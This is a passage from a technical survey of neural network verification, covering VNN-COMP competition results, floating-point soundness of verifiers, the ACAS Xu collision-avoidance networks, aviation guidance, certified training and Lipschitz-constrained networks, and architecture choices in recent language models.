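A certificate for a network whose LayerNorm omits division by the standard deviation applies only to that network. Shi and colleagues trained the standard and altered models separately, so the two differ in weights as well as formula. Even with the same weights, removing the division changes the output. For the input (3, −3), standard LayerNorm gives almost exactly (1, −1), while the altered layer gives (3, −3).

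Transferring a certificate from the altered network to the original requires a proof that their outputs stay close over the whole region. Suppose the altered network's score for "positive" leads its score for "negative" by at least 0.8 on every input in the region. The original network gives the same answer if its lead always differs from the altered network's by less than 0.8. But proving this requires bounds on the original network's LayerNorm, which the alteration was meant to avoid.

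The same limitation affects comparisons between verifiers. BuFFeT tightens only the bounds on attention products. In a model with standard LayerNorm, the division might cause most of the error, so BuFFeT's improvement could be much smaller.

The certificate applies in practice if the altered network is the one people use. This may be possible for some language models. In *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Khara and colleagues removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 models by freezing the standard deviation during fine-tuning, and performance stayed close to the original.

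Removing the division also removes the limit on the length of the vectors that enter attention. *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* finds that attention's sensitivity to small changes is directly related to the length of its input, and uses this to explain why layer normalization is needed. If every vector doubles in length, the similarity scores become four times as large. A network without the division therefore needs another way to keep its vectors small, or attention may become harder to bound.

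## Which networks verifiers handle in competitions and in safety-critical use

Most of the measurements described so far come from researchers testing their own verifier on networks they chose or trained. The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run verifiers from different groups on shared networks since 2020, so it gives a broader view of which architectures verifiers can handle. Its evidence is only observational, because nobody varied the architecture while keeping everything else the same.

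### How the competition works

An instance in VNN-COMP consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Related instances, such as 200 images for the same pair of classifiers, form a benchmark. Researchers and companies propose the benchmarks, and the time limits within one benchmark may total at most six hours. The organizers run all tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost, and teams may adjust their tool's settings before they see the final instances.

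A tool earns 10 points for proving a property or finding a counterexample, gets nothing for running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others score proportionally, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

For most instances, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample that the organizers can replay, so a false proof goes unpenalized if no other tool finds a counterexample. Two of the seven tools ranked in 2025 use methods that can produce false proofs. SobolBox searches for extreme outputs by sampling, and its developer calls its positive answers "high-confidence but unsound". NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. On a benchmark of CIFAR-100 photographs, NNV reported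 190 of 200 properties as proved, but another tool found counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 of NNV's answers were wrong.

### Solved instances by architecture

The table shows the 2025 competition results that Kaulen and colleagues report for the five other tools: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA and nnenum. A tool with no result on a benchmark counts as 0%, so a low median may mean that most tools did not support the network.

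| Benchmark | Parameters | Nonlinear operations | Attention or normalization | Best tool | Median tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | ReLU | none | 100% | 100% |
| SafeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | ReLU | none | 100% | 90.9% |
| SAT ReLU, encoded logical formulas | 100–35,000 | ReLU | none | 100% | 100% |
| Collins RUL, aircraft maintenance | 60,000–262,000 | ReLU | none | 100% | 100% |
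| CORA, small images | 0.6–1.1 million | ReLU | none | 85.0% | 82.2% |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | ReLU | BatchNorm | 64.5% | 43.0% |
| TinyImageNet, photographs | 3.6 million | ReLU | BatchNorm | 87.5% | 51.5% |
| VGGNet16, photographs | 138 million | ReLU, maximum | none | 100% | 77.8% |
| Dist Shift, distorted digits | 342,000–855,000 | ReLU, sigmoid | none | 100% | 100% |
| NN4Sys, database and video systems | 33,000–37 million | ReLU, sigmoid | none | 100% | 20.6% |
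| ML4ACOPF, power grids | 4,000–680,000 | ReLU, sigmoid, sine, squares | none | 91.3% | 0% |
| cGAN, generated images | 0.5–68 million | varies by model | attention in some models | 100% | 100% |
| ViT, photographs | 68,000–76,000 | ReLU, softmax, products | attention, BatchNorm | 62.5% | 33.5% |

The share of instances solved by the best tool is lowest on the ViT benchmark, even though its vision transformers are among the smaller networks. VGGNet16 has about 1,900 times as many parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its instances. But the properties also differ. Some VGGNet16 instances let only a single pixel change, while every ViT instance lets all 3,072 input values change by up to 1/255.

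The cGAN results show how much the number of inputs matters. Some of these models also contain attention, and the largest have tens of millions of parameters, but each has only five inputs. A verifier can split a five-dimensional input region into many boxes and bound the network's output on each one. With 3,072 inputs, cutting every range in half would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

The SAT ReLU networks encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, using a construction similar to the one in the NP-hardness proof. Three of the five tools solved all 100 instances within the time limits. Formulas of this size are small for modern solvers, so the result does not conflict with the theorem.

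Support for architectures beyond ReLU is uneven. Only three of the seven tools have any result on ViT. The developers of nnenum describe it as a verifier for ReLU networks, and it skipped Dist Shift, ML4ACOPF and ViT. It entered NN4Sys, where some networks contain sigmoids, but solved only 11% of the instances. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a chapter of a Leiden thesis, accounts for these differences by grouping benchmarks according to the layer types each verifier supports. It finds that the leading verifiers often solve different instances within those groups, so one tool's failure is weak evidence that a network cannot be verified.

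### The 2026 competition

The July 2026 edition had 13 tools and a main track of 24 benchmarks, which now included ViT, VGGNet16 and ML4ACOPF. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the track's 3,373 instances, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The median tool solved 1,776. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN's share of instances solved rose from 64.5% to 80%, and PyRAT's from 43% to 59.5%, with a new random selection of images and the same 100-second limit.

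Much of the winner α,β-CROWN's performance comes from branch and bound, as a comparison with SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows. SuperSimple runs an attack to look for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN once, without branch and bound. It found nearly as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN (1,007 compared with 1,182) but far fewer proofs (544 compared with 1,982).

Bright, a newcomer, supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU. It entered 11 of the 30 benchmarks across both tracks and still came seventh, which indicates how much of the competition a tool can cover with ReLU alone.

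Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. It solved 3,108 instances in the main track, and the organizers recorded no wrong answers for it. If AI makes strong verifiers this quick to build, missing software support may become a smaller obstacle to verifying less common architectures.

### Limits of the comparison between architectures

The percentages depend heavily on which instances the proposers chose, so they don't measure how many ordinary images a verifier could handle. For ViT, the proposers removed images for which an attack found a counterexample and images that a basic CROWN method could easily verify, so 62.5% is the share solved among images of intermediate difficulty. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks also exclude the easy images but include some with counterexamples.

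Proposers also simplify networks so that verifiers can handle them. The ViT models have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. They use BatchNorm instead of LayerNorm, which removes the division discussed in the previous section. The competition therefore has no results on a standard transformer with LayerNorm for comparison. A benchmark on the stability of a drone controller replaces the equations of motion with a small ReLU network, so that ReLU is the only nonlinearity.

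Verifier developers worked on ReLU first, and methods for choosing splits are still most mature there. The benchmarks also differ in network size, number of inputs, training method and perturbation radius. A lower share for ViT than for VGGNet16 is consistent with the loose bounds measured for attention, but the competition alone cannot show that attention is the cause.

Relusplitter comes closer to a controlled comparison. Given a ReLU network and a property, it produces a network that computes the same function but has more undecided neurons. On a mix of original and altered networks in 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of the instances, and the median of the five tools was 10.9%. The alteration changes neither the function nor the activation, so any added difficulty must come from how the weights represent the function.

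A 2026 benchmark shows that convolutional networks can be slow to verify even after certified training. α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 images for six such networks, and 5% of the runs ended without an answer. Widening one CIFAR-10 network raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but it also raised the share of unfinished runs from 6.6% to 14.3% and lowered certified accuracy from 66.0% to 60.3%. Some of the lost certified accuracy may therefore reflect the time limit rather than a lack of robustness.

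### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

A verifier computes its bounds in floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors can make them slightly wrong. It can keep the bounds valid by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, but this does not account for rounding in the network itself.

If a neuron adds 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000, the exact sum is 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, representable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding the first two numbers gives 100,000,000 again and the final result is 0. Adding the first and last numbers before the 1 gives the correct result. A verifier that uses the second order can therefore prove that the output is 1 even though a device that uses the first order will output 0.

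Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021) that floating-point errors can invalidate real verifiers' results. They found inputs to a trained network that a complete verifier declared robust, then found permitted changes to those inputs that altered the network's answer when it ran. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. *No Soundness in the Real World* presents networks built to detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in deployment. Every verifier tested in that paper was vulnerable.

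These examples required a deliberate search or a malicious designer. For an ordinary network, a proof still holds on the device if its margin is much larger than the possible rounding error, but someone has to bound that error. ReLU has a small advantage because computing max(0, x) adds no rounding error, whereas software libraries can return slightly different values for exponentials and tanh. The affine layers round whichever activation function the network uses. A verifier could instead model the device's arithmetic exactly, though for quantized networks this is PSPACE-hard in the worst case.

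Rounding also affects the competition's results. In 2025 the organizers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, so they scored the tools twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The scores differed greatly on SoundnessBench, a set of 50 instances with hidden counterexamples, where NeuralSAT claimed to have proved 12 properties and CORA 18. All 30 claims earned points under the strict scoring but were marked wrong under the tolerant one.

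A tolerance can also allow two contradictory answers to count as correct. If a property requires an output below 1 and the largest output is 0.9999999, one tool can prove the property while another submits that output as a violation within the tolerance. The 2026 rules therefore treat a counterexample as proof of a violation only if its input satisfies the stated limits exactly and the network's output violates the property in a fixed software environment. A counterexample whose output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001 still earns points, but it can't be used to penalize a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to the boundary may still depend on how the network is run.

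PyRAT is the only tool described in the competition reports as floating-point sound, and the 2026 description limits this claim to CPUs. PyRAT ran on a CPU machine in 2025 but on a machine with a GPU in 2026, so the claim may not cover all of its 2026 results.

### ACAS Xu

The best-known verified networks come from research on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system stored its advice in a lookup table of about two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in a few megabytes. These networks were a prototype, so the proofs about them do not certify an aircraft in service.

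Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network passes these through six layers of 50 ReLU neurons and outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system advises the option with the lowest score. It chooses among the 45 networks based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude.

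Katz and colleagues checked ten properties in 2017 with a verifier called Reluplex. The properties describe sensible advice in particular situations, for example:

- If the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network does not advise "clear of conflict".
- If the other aircraft is close and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn.
- If the aircraft are far apart in altitude, the network never advises a strong turn.

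VNN-COMP uses 186 instances, checking the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Reluplex's original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The first property limits the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex took more than four and a half days in total to prove it for 41 networks, and left four unresolved.

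In 2025, three tools solved all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance. α,β-CROWN typically took 6 to 9 seconds, including about 6 seconds of startup. nnenum took 1 to 3 seconds on most instances without a GPU. Faster machines explain part of the improvement, but much of it must come from better algorithms.

Verification produced 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Most of the counterexamples violate the property that "clear of conflict" never receives the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex could not settle the rule against strong turns at a large altitude difference, but α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in about 6 seconds.

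These networks have only five inputs, which makes them much easier to verify than one might expect from their 300 ReLUs. Dividing each input range into ten gives 100,000 boxes, and in a small box most neurons are always on or always off. Splitting is still necessary, since SuperSimple proved only 54 of the 139 true properties in 2026. A camera-based system with thousands of inputs would lack this advantage, even with the same activation.

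The properties also cover only one piece of advice at a time. A proof that two aircraft never collide would have to account for how they move and respond over many steps, and for sensor errors.

### What aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work with them. Applicants have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, and verify that the trained model is stable and robust in them. They also have to check that converting the model for the aircraft's hardware doesn't harm its behavior, so the difference between exact and rounded arithmetic matters in practice. In November 2025 EASA began turning this guidance into formal rules with a proposal on AI trustworthiness.

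The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked together on a process standard for how developers specify, train, test and document a machine-learned component, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Neither this standard nor EASA's guidance prescribes an activation function or an architecture. Formal verification is one way to provide evidence of robustness, and that evidence is easier to produce for a network that verifiers handle well.

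The Collins RUL benchmark is the closest link between this guidance and an actual choice of architecture. Collins Aerospace, which published a report with EASA on formal methods for machine learning in 2023, proposed three networks that estimate an aircraft component's remaining useful life (RUL). They contain only convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLU. The properties to be verified include robustness to sensor changes of 5% to 40% and monotonicity, meaning the estimate moves in the expected direction when certain readings change. Seven tools solved all 62 instances in 2026.

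These networks show that a company can state useful requirements for an aviation component and check them with existing tools. They are weak evidence that regulation led designers to choose ReLU. ReLU was already a standard choice for convolutional networks, and the ACAS Xu prototypes used it several years before EASA published its guidance.

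## Training experiments that build networks to be verifiable

A designer can also make verifiability a goal of training. Training the same architecture with and without this goal makes it possible to measure how much the goal reduces accuracy.

### Training on the provable worst case

Ordinary training lowers the network's loss, a number that grows as the correct label's score falls behind the others. A robust network needs a low loss on every image within ε of a training image, but computing the highest loss in that region is as hard as verification. Adversarial training runs an attack and trains on the worst image it finds, which may underestimate the highest loss. Certified training instead lowers an upper bound that a verifier computes, and this bound may be higher than any loss in the region.

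Certified training usually relies on interval bound propagation, which computes a range for every score. The certified loss uses the worst case, in which the correct label is at its lower bound and all the others are at their upper bounds. Suppose there are two labels. On the unaltered image, the correct one scores 3, with a range of [2, 4], and the other scores 2, with a range of [1, 3]. The ordinary loss is ln(1 + e²⁻³) = 0.31. The certified loss uses 2 for the correct label and 3 for the other, which gives ln(1 + e³⁻²) = 1.31. Training can reduce the certified loss by increasing the correct label's lead or narrowing the ranges. To keep training stable, the designer starts with a tiny perturbation radius and gradually raises it to ε.

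### Why looser bounds train better networks

Training on interval bounds usually gives better networks than training on tighter bounds. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same convolutional networks with five kinds of bounds and certified each network with the bounds used to train it. The tightness score measures how much each method can certify on an ordinary network, and a higher score means tighter bounds.

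| Bounds used in training | Tightness score | Certified, digits, ε = 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox (linear, but intervals for undecided neurons) | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| Intervals, with CROWN for the output | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Zonotopes | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

On any network, hBox certifies every image that intervals certify, so the best weights for interval bounds would do at least as well under hBox. Training with hBox must therefore do worse because gradient descent does not find such weights.

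Jovanović and colleagues give two reasons. One is that some bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. Take the network ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1] and one trainable constant w between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is always 1, and interval bounds give exactly 1. CROWN's lower line for the ReLU switches from slope 0 to slope 1 as w rises past 0, because the neuron's input range then extends further above zero than below it. CROWN therefore gives a lower bound of 1 when w is just below 0, but a lower bound of w, which is almost 0, when w is just above 0. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump.

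The other reason is that tighter bounds can depend on the weights in a complicated way. If we move the first layer's weights along a straight line, interval bounds change piecewise linearly, while CROWN's bounds change as ratios of polynomials, because the slope of the triangle's upper edge is a ratio and these slopes combine from layer to layer. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the polynomials' degree can reach 60,000, and gradient descent easily gets stuck on such a function.

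Jovanović and colleagues also tested the effect of jumps more directly. When they widened every interval before each ReLU by 1 on both sides, training certified 80.0% of the digits. They also tried widening the intervals by an amount that varied between 0 and 1 and jumped as the weights changed, which always gives tighter bounds than widening by 1. The certified share rose to 81.8% with few jumps but fell to 57.0% with a thousand times as many. None of their attempts to repair the tighter relaxations beat plain intervals, because removing the jumps usually made the bounds looser or more complicated.

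### Mixing attacks with interval bounds

Newer methods train partly on attacks and leave more of the proof to branch and bound. SABR first runs an attack and then computes interval bounds only for a small box around the image it finds. MTL-IBP adds the two losses:

(1 − α) · (loss on the attacked image) + α · (loss from interval bounds).

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) used α = 0.004 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and α = 0.5 at ε = 8/255. Neither SABR nor MTL-IBP trains on a valid bound for the whole region, but this doesn't weaken the certificates, because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

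In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) measured how close interval bounds come to the best possible bounds on a simplified version of each trained network. At small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest interval bounds. At large radii, all the networks had much tighter interval bounds, and the pattern was less clear. So a network can be verifiable without tight interval bounds if the verifier can split neurons.

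### Fewer neurons to split

In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) trained networks to have fewer undecided neurons. For a neuron whose input ranges from l to u, they added a small multiple of −tanh(1 + l·u) to the loss. The product l·u is negative exactly when the neuron is undecided. A range of [−1, 2] gives a penalty of 0.76, while [1, 2] gives −0.995, so training pushes the range to one side of zero.

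They started from adversarial training and added one change at a time. The table shows their results for digits at ε = 0.1. The verifier's time limit per image was an hour in the first row and two minutes in the others.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Proved robust | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| + penalty on large weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 s |
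| + removal of tiny weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 s |
| + removal of rarely switching ReLUs | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
| + penalty on undecided neurons | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.49 s |

The share of images that withstood an attack stayed at 95.1% after the last step. The added proofs therefore came from easier verification, and the step lowered accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point. A stronger penalty left 16% as many undecided neurons as no penalty and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered accuracy by a full percentage point.

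The penalty lowered accuracy much more on CIFAR-10. At ε = 8/255, it raised the share of images proved robust from 7.1% to 20.3%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 50.7% to 40.5%, and the share that withstood an attack fell from 31.3% to 26.8%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more undecided neurons.

### Current accuracies beside ordinary training

The next table compares three ways of training a seven-layer convolutional ReLU network. The results for ordinary training come from Mao and colleagues, and those for adversarial training and CC-Dist come from De Palma. CC-Dist is a certified training method that also trains the network to match the internal features of an adversarially trained teacher network. The MTL-IBP results come from Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), who tuned existing methods more thoroughly in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based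 Certified Training*. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, and ImageNet64 has ImageNet's 1,000 classes at 64 × 64 pixels.

| Dataset and ε | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Withstood attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | ordinary | 91.3% | – | – |
| | adversarial | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| | CC-Dist | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| | MTL-IBP | 79.9% | – | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0% |
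| | CC-Dist | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | ordinary | 48.0% | – | – |
| | adversarial | 47.2% | 34.2% | 17.4% |
| | CC-Dist | 43.9% | 32.3% | 27.6% |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.8% | – | 30.7% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | adversarial | 40.3% | 25.3% | 0% |
| | CC-Dist | 28.6% | 18.4% | 14.1% |

De Palma verified the adversarially trained networks on only 500 images each, because branch and bound takes so long on them. The comparison also leaves out some of the accuracy given up for verifiability, since larger ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

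The certified results are somewhat optimistic because both papers tuned the training settings on the test images, as is common in this field. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned them on separate images, the trade-offs were worse for every method at ε = 2/255.

The best way to use a teacher isn't settled. De Palma got better results by imitating the teacher's features than by imitating its output scores. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, imitate only the scores and do not use the teacher in the interval bounds. In their own comparison, this raised certified accuracy by up to 5.4 percentage points over imitating features.

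### Changes of activation, normalization, width and depth

Most of these experiments vary the training method and keep the architecture fixed, so they reveal less about the choice of components. An exception is BatchNorm, which improves interval training when added before every ReLU, according to Mao and colleagues. The networks in the last table all use it. It adds no work for the verifier because it merges into a neighboring layer after training.

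De Palma replaced ReLU with tanh in the seven-layer network at ε = 2/255. The tanh network had an ordinary accuracy of 72.4%, and CROWN without splitting certified 49.4%. In the tests of Kaulen and colleagues, a ReLU network trained with MTL-IBP had an ordinary accuracy of 80.0%, and CROWN alone certified 50.1%. The tanh network thus seems less accurate but about as provable. This is weak evidence against tanh, because the training methods differ and researchers have spent years tuning them for ReLU.

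Kaulen and colleagues also compared networks with five, seven and nine layers and different widths. A wide seven-layer network gave very good trade-offs, but for SABR more than half of the best trade-offs came from networks of standard width. Their limit of 300 seconds per image may have favored smaller networks. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment on digits at ε = 0.3, a larger network withstood attacks on 93.3% of images, compared with 92.1% for a smaller one, but the share proved robust within the time limit fell from 80.7% to 59.6%. Extra capacity can improve a network while making proofs about it slower, as it did for the widened network in the 2026 competition.

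### Networks with a small Lipschitz constant by construction

As explained earlier, a limited Lipschitz constant gives a certificate without bound propagation. If each score has a constant of L and the highest score leads the next by a margin m, the certified radius is

m / (2L).

For example, L = 1 and a margin of 0.6 give a radius of 0.3. Computing the radius takes one run of the network and one division, even for a network with billions of parameters.

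A small L is hard to find. Computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard, so designers multiply the constants of its layers, which can greatly overestimate the true value. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) explains that the product becomes meaningful if the layers preserve the length of gradients. An orthogonal matrix, which only rotates or reflects its input, has this property.

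Sorting activations such as MaxMin preserve the norm of the gradient during backpropagation, but ReLU does not, so sorting activations replaced ReLU in Lipschitz-constrained networks. Preserving the gradient norm lets these networks reach larger slopes within their Lipschitz bound, which allows larger margins and therefore larger certified radii.

Forcing L to equal 1 can still make training harder. Multiplying all scores by ten multiplies both m and L by ten and leaves the radius unchanged, but it changes the training loss and therefore the trained network. *LiST* (2026) argues that fixing L at 1 often keeps networks from reaching the margins that certification needs, and treats the scale of the scores as part of the Lipschitz constant.

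When every pixel may change by up to ε, SortNet is the best-performing network of this type. In the figures De Palma collected, it is well ahead of ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with an ordinary accuracy of 54.8% and a certified accuracy of 40.4%. It compares less well with ReLU networks at smaller radii. Its ordinary and certified accuracies are 67.7% and 56.9% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, and only 14.8% and 9.5% on ImageNet64.

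Lipschitz networks work best when the radius is a Euclidean distance. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trains the largest ones, with one to two billion parameters, on ImageNet. Its architecture combines orthogonal matrices with an activation based on the absolute value, and mixes information between parts of an image by shifting values between positions. At ε = 1 it raises certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points over earlier Lipschitz networks. These radii are not comparable with the ones in the table. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 0.43, but a Euclidean certificate for that distance also covers a much larger change to a single pixel.

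### Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

This method does not carry over directly to transformers. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that ordinary dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Three tokens are enough to see why. Let each token be a single number that serves as its own query, key and value, and let the tokens be x, t and −t. The output at the first token is

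(x·exp(x²) + t·exp(xt) − t·exp(−xt)) / (exp(x²) + exp(xt) + exp(−xt)).

At x = 0 all three scores are zero, so the weights are equal and the output is 0. A small increase in x shifts weight from −t to t, and the slope of the output at x = 0 is (1 + 2t²)/3. The slope is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10, and 6,667 for t = 100, so no constant bounds it for every t. The general proof also uses a zero token, where the slope grows with the variance of the other tokens.

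Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if the token vectors cannot exceed a fixed length. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that this constant grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens, so a text 100 times longer raises the upper bound by a factor of ten. LayerNorm limits the length of the vectors that enter attention, but its own Lipschitz constant is over 300 with common settings. A designer who wants a small constant for the whole transformer therefore has to limit the vectors in some other way.

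*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) limits the weight matrices throughout training. A transformer with a Lipschitz constant below 2 predicted 60% of tokens correctly on Shakespeare's text. On internet text, a 145-million-parameter model with a constant below 10 reached 21% accuracy, while an ordinary baseline reached 39.4%. Matching the baseline required raising the bound to 10²⁶⁴. With that bound, even a gap of 10 between the two highest scores certifies a radius of less than 10⁻²⁶², which is too small to be useful.

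The constrained models trained stably without layer normalization. Switching from the standard AdamW optimizer to the newer Muon gave the same accuracy with a smaller upper bound on the network's sensitivity. The figure of 10²⁶⁴ is only an upper bound, and the true constant could be far smaller.

### Whether verification or robustness causes the loss

Certified networks might be less accurate because robustness itself reduces accuracy, or because current methods can prove robustness only for unusually simple networks. Adversarial training helps separate these explanations because it aims for robustness without regard to whether it can be proved. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, accuracy falls by 3 percentage points from ordinary to adversarial training and by almost 7 more from adversarial training to CC-Dist. At ε = 8/255, the two losses are 13 and 23 points. In both cases, most of the loss occurs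 in the second step, where robustness must also be provable, even though the adversarially trained networks withstand more attacks than the CC-Dist networks.

An attack can miss counterexamples, so the adversarially trained networks may be less robust than they appear. At ε = 2/255, the true share of robust images could be anywhere from the 1.2% that the verifier proved robust to the 73.3% that withstood the attack. If it is well below 64%, CC-Dist trades some accuracy for real robustness.

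Improvements over time also suggest that the training methods cause the loss of accuracy. In 2021, interval training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 gave an ordinary accuracy of 66.8% and a certified accuracy of 52.9%. By 2026, Kaulen and colleagues had reached 82.0% and 64.1% with SABR at the same radius. If robustness itself required a fixed loss of accuracy, better training could not have raised both figures by more than ten percentage points.

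At ε = 8/255, by contrast, progress has stalled. With careful tuning, plain interval training reaches 52.6% ordinary accuracy and 35.1% certified accuracy, close to the newest methods. A stronger verifier could add at most 1.3 points to CC-Dist's certified accuracy, because the remaining images fail under attack. SortNet, however, certifies 5 points more at almost the same ordinary accuracy, so the limit near 35% is at least partly due to training ReLU networks on interval bounds.

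The best evidence that some images are intrinsically hard comes from digits at ε = 0.3. Mao and colleagues trained six networks, each with a different certified method, and found 452 of the 10,000 test images that none of the networks could certify. If the failures were independent, there should have been almost no such images. But all six methods use interval bounds and the same architecture, so they could also share a weakness. Either way, certified training lowers ordinary accuracy only slightly on this task, from 99.5% with ordinary training to 98.7% for the best certified networks.

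The Lipschitz results for language models don't show whether the bound of 10²⁶⁴ reflects real sensitivity or just the looseness of multiplying layer constants. Telling these apart would require measuring how far the model's outputs move when its inputs change.

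## Experiments that replace activations, normalization and attention in language models

Most certified training uses image classifiers, so it provides little evidence about how much performance a language model would lose by using verifiable components. Better evidence comes from experiments that replace one component of a language model and measure the change in its loss or benchmark scores. Researchers ran most of these experiments to make models faster or easier to interpret, and they did not measure how much easier the altered models are to verify.

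### What current models use

The table lists the components of some recent open-weight models. Qwen3's entries come from *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports. The entries for NVIDIA's models come from *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) changes the attention of DeepSeek-V3 but keeps most other details, and *FlatAttention* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V3's activation and normalization. The last row comes from *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). Many of these reports use Swish's other name, SiLU.

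| Model | Activation | Normalization | Layers that connect tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | SwiGLU | RMSNorm, plus normalized queries and keys | softmax attention |
| Nemotron Nano 2 | squared ReLU | RMSNorm | 6 attention, 28 Mamba-2 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | squared ReLU | RMSNorm | attention and Mamba-2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Swish | RMSNorm | attention over compressed text |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Swish and sigmoid in the recurrent layers | RMSNorm | 3 Gated DeltaNet for each attention layer |

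Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet are recurrent layers. Like the state space models discussed earlier, they carry a fixed-size memory from token to token.

Several of these models also use mixture-of-experts layers, which the verification experiments above do not cover. In such a layer, a small router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, called experts. Moonshot AI's 2.8-trillion-parameter *Kimi K3* selects 16 of 896 experts per token, which allows about 10³⁴ combinations in a single layer. The output can jump when a small change in the input alters the selection, so a verifier has to prove that the selection stays the same over the whole input region or cover every selection that can occur.

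### ReLU against gated units

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, trained the same transformer with each of eight kinds of feed-forward unit. The model has 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers and learns to fill in missing stretches of text. Gated units need three weight matrices instead of two, so he made the gated layers a third narrower to keep the number of parameters equal. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) made a similar comparison with models of 223 million parameters.

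The table gives the final loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token. A loss that is 0.01 higher means about 1% less probability for the correct token. As before, g and h are affine functions of the layer's input.

| Unit | Formula | Loss, 2020 | Loss, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU(g) | 1.677 | 1.865 |
| GELU | GELU(g) | 1.679 | 1.863 |
| Swish | Swish(g) | 1.683 | 1.865 |
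| Bilinear | g · h | 1.648 | – |
| ReGLU | ReLU(g) · h | 1.645 | 1.832 |
| SwiGLU | Swish(g) · h | 1.636 | – |
| GEGLU | GELU(g) · h | 1.633 | 1.807 |

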